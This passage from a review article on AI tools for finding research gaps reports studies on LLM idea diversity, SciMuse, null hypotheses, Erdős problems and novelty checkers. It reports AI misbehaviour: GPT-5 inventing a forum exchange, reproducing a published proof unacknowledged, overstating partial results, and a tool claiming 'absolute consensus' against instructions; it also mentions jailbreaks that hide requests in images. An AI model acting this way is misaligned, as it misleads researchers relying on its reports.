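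At 0.7, the setting that produced the ideas, the program recovered ten combinations of any kind, fewer than half as many as random choice would. This is hard to interpret because the method aims to find ideas researchers wouldn't think of. Its suggestions should be absent from next year's papers if it works, but they would also be absent if they were bad. A test against future papers can support a mild preference for unavailable ideas, but it provides almost no evidence about a strong one. Sourati and Evans could use computed properties to tell the two explanations apart, but LLM research has no equivalent.

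One year is too short for ideas that are supposed to take longer to reach. The real interval was even shorter for some papers, because 1,395 of the 7,920 papers from 2025 came from the ICLR conference, which took its submissions in autumn 2024.

### Comparison with language models

An LLM could also pick the combinations itself. Artiles and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of all 273 atoms and asked for novel, feasible combinations. In one condition each model chose one combination per request over 300 separate requests, and in the other it chose all 300 at once. The researchers measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct items in a collection after allowing for overlap. The score is 300 if no two combinations share an atom and 1 if they are all the same.

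| Method | Vendi score for 300 combinations | Share with a near-duplicate (two or more atoms in common) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-availability search | 225.2 | 51.3% |
| Claude, all at once | 197.9 | 81.7% |
| Gemini, all at once | 182.7 | 94.0% |
| Gemini, one at a time | 97.4 | 94.0% |
| Claude, one at a time | 56.5 | 96.3% |
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8.0% |

When asked for one idea at a time, Claude included sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable parts, in 43% of its choices, and Gemini did so in 26%. No atom appeared in more than 7% of the combinations from the low-availability search. The comparison supports the claim that these models keep returning to a few popular subjects. But most of Claude's disadvantage in diversity disappeared when it had access to its earlier choices, so it is better to ask an LLM for many ideas together. Diversity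 also doesn't guarantee quality, since random combinations are diverse too.

There is much less evidence about quality. Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science each read one idea from each of four sources, so each idea had only one rater. On a five-point scale, the low-availability search and Claude tied at 4.03, followed by random combinations at 3.75 and Gemini at 3.68. Random combinations scored close to the rest, perhaps because the same LLM wrote up the ideas from every source and could make almost any three atoms sound reasonable. The raters also scored how likely a typical researcher would be to propose each idea. These scores are the best existing check on availability, but the published table of ratings omits them.

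Most of the remaining evidence on quality comes from an LLM judge, GPT-5.5. In 360 comparisons, ideas from the low-availability search won 55.6% of their matches, Gemini's 54.4%, Claude's 48.9% and random ones 41.1%. After the researchers kept only the top half of each method's ideas by win rate, the search's ideas won 72.2% and Claude's 27.8%. The judge's instructions were to prefer plausible ideas that the research community was less likely to propose. The search was designed to produce such ideas, so these results are stronger evidence that it did so than that its ideas were better.

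Artiles and colleagues then had an AI research program run short experiments on ten ideas from each source and write reports. On average, the judge put reports from the low-availability search slightly ahead of Claude's. Eight of Claude's ten reports used sparse autoencoders or similar interpretability tools, although only two of its original ideas had. None of the ten reports from the low-availability search did. To check the judge, the researchers asked 50 people with relevant degrees to compare ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with them 68% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (58%). This is mildly reassuring about the judge's comparisons of finished reports, but the check didn't cover its judgments of originality.

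Two of the researchers, Martin Weiss and Nasim Rahaman, co-founded Tiptree, a company that develops commercial tools for finding research ideas. Tiptree funded the study, and Alejandro Artiles did the work during an internship there. The researchers report unflattering results, such as the ten hits at 0.7. But they chose the judge's criterion and the measures of quality, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

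### What a low availability score can mean

Every atom comes from published papers, so the method can only recombine concepts that already exist. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls such a system a "cultural alien", because its suggestions are unfamiliar but scientists can still understand them. It contrasts this with a "cognitive alien", whose predictions no human scientist could understand. Suggestions are easier to judge when people can understand them, but a search through old concepts would miss a question that needs a new one. How often this happens is hard to say. About 26% of the statements in the 2025 papers fitted none of the older atoms closely enough to count, but by design the same was true of 20% of the earlier statements.

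Publications also understate what people have considered, because they leave out what researchers read, the projects they dropped and the experiments that failed. Artiles and colleagues therefore treat availability as a lower bound. A combination may score as unavailable even though several laboratories have tried it and given up. Sourati and Evans suggest that future systems could use negative knowledge, meaning claims that researchers know to be false, but much of this knowledge is as hard to find in print as the failed experiments.

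A low score also cannot show whether researchers have neglected a combination or deliberately avoided it, as with the bird flu experiments they paused in 2012. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend screening the output, with a separate safety analysis before anyone applies the method to a field whose findings could be misused. They consider machine learning papers low-risk, but that is debatable because one of their own atoms describes how attackers get around a model's refusals by hiding harmful requests in images.

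## Asking language models for gaps and research questions

Artiles and colleagues used a language model only to write up combinations that another program had chosen. A simpler method is to give a model some papers and ask what questions they leave open. A model can look for contradictions, doubtful assumptions and missing evidence, none of which shows up as a missing link in a graph. In practice, though, most of the gaps models propose are still missing links.

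### The steps of a pipeline

In a typical pipeline, a program retrieves papers on a subject and a language model summarises them. The model lists the gaps it finds in the summaries and turns each into a research question. The program then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining questions. Errors at each step carry forward to the next.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* tested the early steps on articles about the Spanish plume. A published review had identified 102 articles that use the term, so Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues could count what each tool missed. The five tools each found between 7 and 42 of the articles, and together they found 57. Limited access caused much of the problem. When the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 79 instead of 15. The original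 searches also favoured recent work, finding 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A pipeline with this bias will tend to propose questions that older papers have answered.

Claude, Codex and NotebookLM (Google's tool for working with uploaded documents) then received all 102 articles and recorded how each one used the term. Nearly all their quotations were accurate, and they recognised all 18 articles that discuss the plume at length. But Claude also put 40% of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing into this group, and Codex and NotebookLM each put in more than three quarters. This makes a subject look better studied than it is. The tools also overstated how far the articles agreed, and one wrote of "absolute consensus" despite an instruction not to describe anything as consensus without evidence. A summary like this hides unresolved conflicts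 before the model starts looking for gaps.

A pipeline can ask a language model for one research question at a time or for many at once. Artiles and colleagues got more varied results when they asked for many at once.

Two versions of a question may share few words, so a program that removes duplicates usually compares embeddings and merges questions whose similarity is above a threshold. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) set such a threshold in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* to detect paraphrases of scientists' hypotheses. They had a model write 20,000 paraphrases of 1,000 hypotheses, then chose a threshold that caught 95% of the paraphrases. The same method would work for questions, but a threshold loose enough to catch most paraphrases may also merge different questions, such as "Does magnesium prevent migraine?" and "Does magnesium stop a migraine attack?"

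To rank questions, a model can score each one separately or compare them in pairs. Some systems also use the comparisons to improve the candidates. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes Co-Scientist, in which several agents based on Google's Gemini model generate, criticise, compare and refine hypotheses. Researchers asked it for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and tested some of its suggestions on four lines of cancer cells. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against one of the lines and less active against two others. A second system, Robin, also analyses experimental results and proposes the next experiment. Both systems have produced suggestions worth testing, but people chose the diseases, so the results don't show whether a model would identify a problem that nobody had asked it about.

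### Proposing future work for a field with a known review

Al Kalbani and colleagues compared the tools' gaps with the research recommendations at the end of the Spanish plume review. NotebookLM listed four gaps that the articles had stated, and only one was close to a recommendation. The gaps from Codex and Claude were much closer. Both sets included settling what counts as a Spanish plume and tracing where the air comes from across many events, and Codex's also included studying plumes that produce no storms. Claude also found that some articles use the name for the dry air aloft and others for the moist air beneath it, a conflict that can't be seen in any single article.

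However, the tools' instructions helped them by listing ten themes, four of which reflected concerns the review had raised, including the different uses of the term. The review had also been public for over a year, so the models may have seen it in training. Even without these problems, matching an expert's recommendations shows that a tool can find gaps an expert already knows about. This is useful to a newcomer, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the tool can find questions nobody has asked.

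The expert reviewer who preferred Claude's gaps was the lead author of the original review. A second specialist rated the three answers about equally. For the synthesis as a whole, both scored every tool lower on insight than on accuracy. The instructions may partly explain this, because they penalised unsupported statements and did not ask for interpretation. Forbidding a model to go beyond its sources may reduce invented facts, but it also discourages the inferences that lead to implicit gaps.

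### Whether a concept graph helps

A concept graph can supply a language model with combinations of concepts to build ideas from. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested whether this improves the ideas. Gu and Krenn built a system called SciMuse around a graph of 123,128 concepts from 58 million papers and used it to write proposals for 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, nearly all of them natural scientists.

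Each proposal was for a collaboration between the group leader and another researcher. GPT-4 received the titles of up to seven recent papers by each of them. For a third of the proposals, it also received a pair of concepts, one from each researcher's work, that a neural network predicted would attract citations. For another third it received a random pair, and for the rest only the titles. The model suggested four ways to combine the two fields, criticised them, and repeated this twice. It then wrote a project title, an aim and two research questions.

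The leaders rated 4,451 proposals from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"):

| What GPT-4 received | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and a pair with high predicted citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| Titles and a random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Titles only | 2.41 | 26.2% |

The most common rating was 1, given to 37% of the proposals. The graph made no clear difference, and pairs with high predicted citations scored slightly lower than random ones. Gu and Krenn found that concepts with many links and citations raised a pair's predicted impact but lowered the leaders' interest. This fits their earlier forecasts, in which "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" ranked highest.

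A graph might still help ensure that a search covers a whole field, a benefit that average ratings wouldn't show. The leaders also judged only whether an idea deserved further thought. Nobody checked how many of the questions already had answers, so the study doesn't show how many of the interesting ideas were gaps.

A smaller test compared the model with seven doctoral students, who wrote 148 ideas from the same kind of material. Six group leaders rated the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. They gave a 4 or 5 to 29.1% of the students' ideas, 25.0% of GPT-4's and 32.5% of those from the newer GPT-5.2. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the result is weak evidence of what a researcher can find in a month of reading.

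The graph was more useful for choosing among finished proposals. A small neural network, given only graph features and not the text, learned to predict the leaders' ratings. About 49% of its top five suggestions had received a 4 or 5, compared with 24% of all the proposals that used concept pairs. GPT-4o reached 46% by comparing proposals in pairs, without using any ratings. The network had an advantage because Gu and Krenn divided the ratings at random, so it could train on other ratings by the same leaders and may have partly learned which of them rated generously. Still, doubling the share of interesting ideas would save a reader a good deal of time.

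### What models do with a gap once they have it

Bao and colleagues ran a much larger study, covering 121,640 preprints whose authors were invited to rate hypotheses about the subjects of their own papers. Biology accounted for 68% of the preprints and medicine for 20%, with the rest from social science and chemistry. For each preprint, a model extracted the puzzle it addressed, the background to the puzzle and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers asked another 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and the background alone, and discarded any material that gave away the authors' answer. Each author rated five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

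The puzzle came from the authors' paper, so somebody had already found the gap. The study therefore tests what models do after a gap has been found, and its clearest finding is that they almost never suggest an expected effect might be absent.

Bao and colleagues counted null hypotheses, such as "A has no effect on B", only when the absence of an effect was the actual prediction. The papers' authors had proposed at least one in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them far less often. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors had predicted a null result, no model predicted one. Giving the models more of the paper did not remove the difference, and a system that searched the web also rarely proposed a null hypothesis.

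Even people rarely propose null hypotheses, but the shortage matters for finding gaps because questioning an untested assumption often means asking whether an effect that everyone expects is really there.

One likely cause is the file drawer problem, which keeps many null results out of the models' training data. Another possible cause is the later training that makes models agreeable to users, but models without it did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The comparison also favours the authors, who may have written their hypotheses after seeing results. Those who found no effect could then present its absence as their prediction, whereas the models had only the puzzle. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors had preliminary results and experience that no prompt could supply.

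They also looked for a similar change in published work, using 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no statement of a null result or null hypothesis had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed but doesn't prove it. When the researchers asked a model to polish 100,000 older abstracts, the share of null statements didn't change, so language editing alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

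The models did better on diversity, which Bao and colleagues measured by how widely the hypotheses were spread in an embedding space. Ordinary chat models gave similar hypotheses for the same paper, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave hypotheses about as varied as the authors' own.

### What scientists want to pursue

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Each extra point for probability was associated with a rise of 0.31 points in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. This may reflect caution, but the scientists had also just completed a study of the same puzzle, so some of them probably rated a familiar hypothesis as likely to be true because they had evidence for it.

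The group leaders in the SciMuse study were likewise less interested the further the other researcher's field was from their own. Gu and Krenn could not tell whether the group leaders disliked distant combinations or preferred ideas close to their own work. Either way, a pipeline that ranks questions by how much experts like them will tend to favour those close to current research. That makes sense for a laboratory choosing its next project, but it hinders a search for questions with low availability.

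Frequently cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, though they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable. All participants knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the frequently cited scientists' reluctance may reflect their attitude to AI. Hypotheses in the social sciences received the lowest ratings. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse where researchers hold many competing theories, but they have not shown that scientists in different fields use the rating scale in the same way.

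### Replacing the scientists with a judge

Experts cannot review every question from a pipeline that produces thousands. Bao and colleagues tested whether LLMs could do the rating instead. They gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models gave nearly everything a fairly good mark, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the models to use the extremes of the scale made little difference.

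Two of the judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, with averages of 7.30 against 6.20 from DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 against 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists did not rate the authors' hypotheses, so the study can't show that this preference is wrong. The preference is still a reason for caution, especially as Sinhahajari and colleagues found that models and human experts disagreed about whose questions were more novel.

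Bao and colleagues then trained a judge of their own, known as a reward model, on the scientists' preferences. It gives each hypothesis a score *r*, and the probability that a scientist prefers *a* to *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the preferences in the data, with more separation between hypotheses that a scientist rated very differently. The researchers then tested how often the model picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher:

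| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The last row is a little misleading because that judge scored hypotheses separately and often gave two of them nearly the same score, which makes it hard to pick a winner. LLM judges given both hypotheses together were right 53% to 61% of the time, although their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question. The trained model is therefore better than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

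Bao and colleagues also note that their model exceeds the 61% agreement between peer reviewers at 46 conferences. That comparison is weak, because the reviewers were different people judging different papers, while the reward model had to predict one person's choice between two answers to the same puzzle. The model also learned from scientists who preferred probable ideas, so any ranking of questions it produces will favor such ideas too.

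### The kinds of gap that models propose

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* comes closer to testing whether models can find gaps. Chen, Zhao and Cohan collected 11,683 papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. For each, they identified a handful of earlier papers that had probably led to its central idea. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers and proposed a new idea, with a motivation and a method. Another model classified the motivation by the kind of gap it described, using the six patterns introduced earlier and a seventh for shortages of money, data or other resources. Two of the researchers checked 150 of these classifications and mostly agreed with them.

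Only 12.1% of the human ideas began from disconnected literatures. For the models, the share ranged from 47.1% to 64.2%. The methods differed in a similar way, since 5.1% of the human ideas were mainly about combining existing approaches, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. To compare the whole range of gaps, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

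Here *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) are the shares of human and model ideas in category *c*. The result is the proportion of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human shares. This was 35% even for the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The wording of the ideas shows the same habit. Chen and colleagues summarized each idea from people and two of the models in one sentence and identified its main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' sentences and 2.4% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the models' sentences and 9.1% of the human ones. People more often picked out one faulty component or assumption and changed it.

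The obvious objection is that the task invites such answers, since a model with six papers in front of it and instructions to propose one idea will naturally try to connect them. Chen and colleagues tried several variations on two of the models:

| Input and settings | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All papers: standard instructions | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| All papers: more neutral wording | 44.9% | 54.5% |
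| All papers: standard instructions, with thinking mode | 71.1% | 59.1% |
| Sample of 1,000: abstracts | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| Sample of 1,000: summaries of the full papers | 55.1% | 52.1% |

The figures are the shares of ideas based on disconnected literatures. Neither neutral wording nor fuller summaries brought the models close to the human figure. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because even the neutral instructions limited the model to the papers supplied. Human researchers could draw on everything they knew, including their own failed experiments. Their ideas had also made it through writing and publication, while the models gave their first answer. The true difference in how people and models look for gaps is therefore probably smaller than the difference between the figures, but these advantages are unlikely to explain all of it.

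Thinking mode, in which a model reasons before it answers, made both models' ideas less varied. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models are more diverse, but the two studies measured different things. An idea linking diet to migraine and one linking a drug to arthritis are far apart in an embedding, yet Chen and colleagues would put both in the same category. Reasoning may help a model vary its subjects without varying the kind of gap it proposes. Bao and colleagues also supplied the puzzle, so their models did not have to choose a kind of gap.

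This limits what a language model adds to Swanson's method and concept graphs, which already search for disconnected literatures. It might help to ask for each kind of gap separately, for instance by telling a model to list only conflicting results, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Solving problems that people have already posed

These modest results contrast with AI's rapid progress in 2026 on problems that people had already posed. That summer, OpenAI published ten results on problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Even if many attempts failed, these results show that models can do original and difficult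 work once they have a question.

When a model solves one of the Erdős problems, people have already chosen the problem and stated it precisely. Erdős stated some of the problems ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, worked out the most sensible version of each of these. There is also good reason to believe that mathematicians will care about the answer.

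Mathematics has a reliable way to tell success from failure. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that candidate solutions in mathematics take almost no effort to check, so a program can generate many and keep the best. Tests in biomedicine are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. Judging whether a question is worth asking is harder still, because there may be no agreed test.

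Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a proof and only one is correct. A proof checker will accept that one and reject the other 999. Suppose instead that the model writes 1,000 research questions, one of which is excellent, and a judge accepts 90% of excellent questions and 10% of the rest. The judge will probably accept the excellent question along with about 100 others, and somebody would have to read them all to find it. Even this judge is better than any that Bao and colleagues tested.

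Success on posed problems is therefore weak evidence that models can find unposed ones. Solving a hard problem usually involves asking smaller questions, such as whether a simpler case holds, but the solver can judge them by whether they help with the main problem. A search for gaps has no such guide. The poor results on gap-finding are also inconclusive, because SciMuse's main test used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and most of the other systems in these studies are also older than the best now available.

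Models that are better at solving problems can also help search for research questions. In mathematics, a pipeline can give each new question to a strong model and discard any that the model answers at once, since they were probably too easy to be worth a paper. The remaining questions may be deep, badly posed or tedious, so a person still has to read them, but there should be fewer to read.

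## Checking that nobody has already filled the gap

Somebody may have already published the answer to a question that looks like a gap, without having that question in mind. A search for earlier work therefore has to look for the answer as well as the question.

### How to search

The first step is to restate the question in the vocabulary of other fields. One way is to describe, without technical terms, what somebody would change and what they would measure, and then ask how an engineer or a statistician would phrase the question. This finds answers stated in different terms, such as the theorem on subharmonic functions that settled Erdős's question about integrals along a path.

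Searching by method and by result, as well as by topic, finds papers that answer the question while studying a different one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* gives an example from graph theory. A weaker version of one Erdős problem asks for a network that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour, but in which any *m* points include nearly *m*/2 with no links among them. An older paper had built a network that also needs infinitely many colours, and in which any *m* points include nearly *m* that split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of these points, so this network meets both requirements. GPT-5 found the older paper and supplied this last step itself.

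Following citations forward from the nearest papers catches later answers, whatever words they use, but it can be slow. Erdős and Ronald Graham raised another problem in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and GPT-5 Pro found the one with the solution on its first attempt. Forward citations can't lead to an answer that is older than the question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a conjecture that an offhand example by Marshall Hall had disproved in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

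Theses, preprints and forums hold work that never reached a journal, and trial registries list studies that are still running or ended without a paper. Two AI systems separately found the same counterexample to Erdős problem 397, but the problem turned out to be a variant of a question in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a search limited to journals would have missed.

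The last step is to ask a specialist, who may know of attempts that nobody wrote up and can judge whether an apparent answer addresses the question. Asking "Who has tried this, and what happened?" is better than asking "Is this new?" because it prompts the specialist to look for a source.

Recording searches that find nothing also helps. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list of Erdős problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting their unsuccessful searches on the list's website in late 2025. Sawhney and Sellke, who had run GPT-5's searches of the list, call such a record a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

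### What surviving a search is worth

Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates are truly unfilled, and that a search finds the existing work for 80% of the other 70. The search removes 56 candidates and leaves 44, of which 30 are unfilled, so a survivor is unfilled with probability 0.68. A search that finds 95% leaves only 3.5 filled candidates on average, which raises the probability to 0.90. In general,

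P(unfilled, given that it survives) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

Here *p* is the share of candidates that are unfilled at the start, and *s* is the search's recall, the share of filled candidates for which it finds the existing work.

| Recall of the search | Survivor unfilled, if 30% were at the start | Survivor unfilled, if 5% were at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
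| 95% | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The second column applies to generators that produce mostly old ideas. For these, about half the candidates left after even a very good search have already been filled.

The formula assumes that the search never rejects an unfilled candidate. If it wrongly rejects 10% of them, the 0.68 falls only to 0.66, but a tenth of the real gaps are lost. The formula also assumes that every filled candidate is equally easy to catch, which is unlikely. A language model asked for new questions will tend to leave out those whose answers it recognises, so the filled candidates that remain are probably hard to catch.

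Repeating the search helps if the second search misses different papers from the first. Two independent searches, each with 80% recall, together catch 96% of the candidate gaps that have already been filled, and a candidate that passes both is unfilled with probability 0.91. Two searches of the same database with similar words are not independent, so the second may add almost nothing.

Few people who search the literature for an existing answer know the search's recall, the share of existing answers it finds. They can estimate it by including some questions they know have been answered and counting how many of those answers the search finds. The estimate will probably be too high, because the answers people already know about are usually the easy ones to find.

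### Research proposals with unacknowledged sources

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. Thirty-six were new proposals, and 14 were examples that the builders of two idea-generating systems had published as showcases. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and a 4 if a large part of it came from two or three papers without credit.

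Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Six more documents had such scores, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach anyone to confirm them. Including these would raise the share to 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

In one of the published examples, each part of the proposed method matched a part of a 2023 paper on measuring how uncertain a language model is. The proposal had a "resonance graph" where the paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same proposal for novelty without noticing the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for one.

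Experts told to expect plagiarism may find too much of it, and researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more. The study included no human-written proposals, so it doesn't show that models borrow more than researchers do. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models. Because the scores concern methods, a proposal with a borrowed method could still have addressed a question that nobody had answered.

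### What happened to the Erdős problems

Bloom's list provides a larger test. When a problem is marked open there, at least one professional mathematician has usually searched the internet for a solution without finding one. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to search for a solution to every problem marked open. It found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although GPT-5 overstated some of the partial results.

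That December, Feng and colleagues gave the 700 problems still marked open to Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. It produced 212 answers that its own checker marked as possibly right. People could grade 200 of them and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had meant. For five of the 13, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature. It solved another three itself, but people later found older solutions. The remaining five solutions seemed to be new.

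The hardest part of the project was finding out whether earlier solutions existed and whether the answers fitted the intended problems, rather than checking the proofs. At one stage nine solutions had seemed new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives a later count of four new solutions and nine old ones, so fewer than half of the nine turned out to be new. That fraction is worse than the 0.68 in the example above, even though the team included expert mathematicians.

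On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333, presenting it as the first solution that an AI had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. A forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can rule one out.

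*From Solvers to Research* counts the entries in a public record of AI work on the list up to June 2026. AI had helped search the literature on 77 problems. For 57 problems, the record lists AI work with little human help and no comparable earlier work. For 24, somebody later found comparable earlier work. If the two groups don't overlap, about 30% of the results that first seemed new had some precedent, and that share can only rise as people find more old papers. The record is a rough guide because it mixes complete solutions with partial and incorrect ones.

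By August the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Some of the progress was plainly original, including OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May. When *FrontierMath Erdős* came out, the best of five models had solved 3% of the 68 hard problems Bloom selected for it, on a budget of $300 each. Forgotten answers are less of a worry with famous problems, since many people would recognise an existing solution.

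Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians' own results rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. They think AI results are redundant so often because many of the solutions are so simple that they wouldn't have attracted attention if a person had found them. A gap-finder that produces thousands of small questions is likely to have the same problem, without a forum of mathematicians to point out its mistakes.

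### How well automated checkers work

An automated checker has to find the right earlier paper and then recognise that it matches. Gupta and Pruthi tested these two abilities separately. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals, and measured how often a model detected the copying:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
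| An academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only what it remembered from training | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when given the original, so the main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it had written the disguised copies. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, the plagiarism service Turnitin and the literature search tool OpenScholar caught none. If 30% of candidate gaps were unfilled at the start, a candidate that passed a check with GPT-4o's recall of 68.5% would be unfilled with probability 0.58. Real cases are harder, because each of these proposals copied a single paper.

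Better retrieval can make a checker much better at recognising ideas that have already been published. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) built a checker that collects papers by keyword and by matching passages, then keeps the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. A language model picks the ten that best match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. On 58 ideas already in the literature, the full system recognised 90% as not novel, compared with 5% for keyword search alone. Replacing only the last step with a ranking by general relevance cut the figure to 14%, although about eight of the ten chosen papers stayed the same, so a verdict can apparently depend on one or two papers. The test included no novel ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The system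 was 81% accurate on a set of 32 ideas labelled by experts, 13 of which were also among the 58.

These checks all rely on titles and abstracts, which often leave out the answer. The solution to Erdős problem 1043 was in a side remark that even the paper's published review doesn't mention. A 1981 paper also answers problem 1089 in a side remark, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. A checker needs the full text to find such remarks, but much of it is behind subscriptions.

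A model may also have the right papers and still misjudge them. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) asked seven models to rate the novelty of ideas from machine learning papers on a scale of 1 to 5. For each idea, the models received the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works. Schopf and Färber then compared the models' scores with those of the papers' reviewers. No model gave a 1, meaning "not novel", to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it. GPT-5, one of the two best models, was off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have been off by 0.86. The models' written reasons were much better than their scores and resembled the reviewers' reasons, so a person may learn more from a model's comparison of papers than from its score.

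The most recent checker, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, splits a proposal into its separate claims. A language model compares each claim with similar ones from earlier papers and rates how fully each earlier claim covers it, from 0 to 1. With the ratings in descending order, the claim's overall coverage is

(*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

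A claim gets a coverage of 0.50 if one paper covers it completely and nine others are unrelated, or if ten papers each cover half of it. This makes coverage a questionable measure of novelty, because ten partial answers may not fill a gap that a single complete answer would. A stronger model makes the final decision from the individual matches, which probably corrects many such cases.

This checker caught 97% of 380 disguised papers and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of 400 ideas that researchers later pursued. But Liu and colleagues had placed each original in a pool of at most 20 papers, so the 97% measures how often the checker recognizes the original once it has been found. If a search of the whole literature found the original 70% of the time, the checker would catch about 68% of disguised papers.

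Liu and colleagues also measured how often checkers mistake a near match for an exact one. Without the comparison of claims, the model that makes their checker's final decision rejected 11.8% of the ideas that were later pursued. When they added one old contribution to each of 100 new proposals, their checker kept 91 of them and the best existing checker kept 76. These errors discard real gaps, often because of a paper that answers a slightly different question. A small difference in definition can decide whether a paper fills a gap. The 1984 theorem settles Erdős's integral question only because its definition of a subharmonic function allows the function to be infinite at some points, and somebody had to read the paper closely to confirm this.

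Invented references also make a gap look filled, but they are easy to catch by opening the source. When the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, it falsely claimed that one of them had asked the same thing on a forum and received an answer. It later produced a correct and elegant proof, which they took to be new until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same argument almost three years earlier. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro later found Alon's paper. After a model answers a question, a sensible precaution is to search the literature again for that answer.

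### Failures that nobody published

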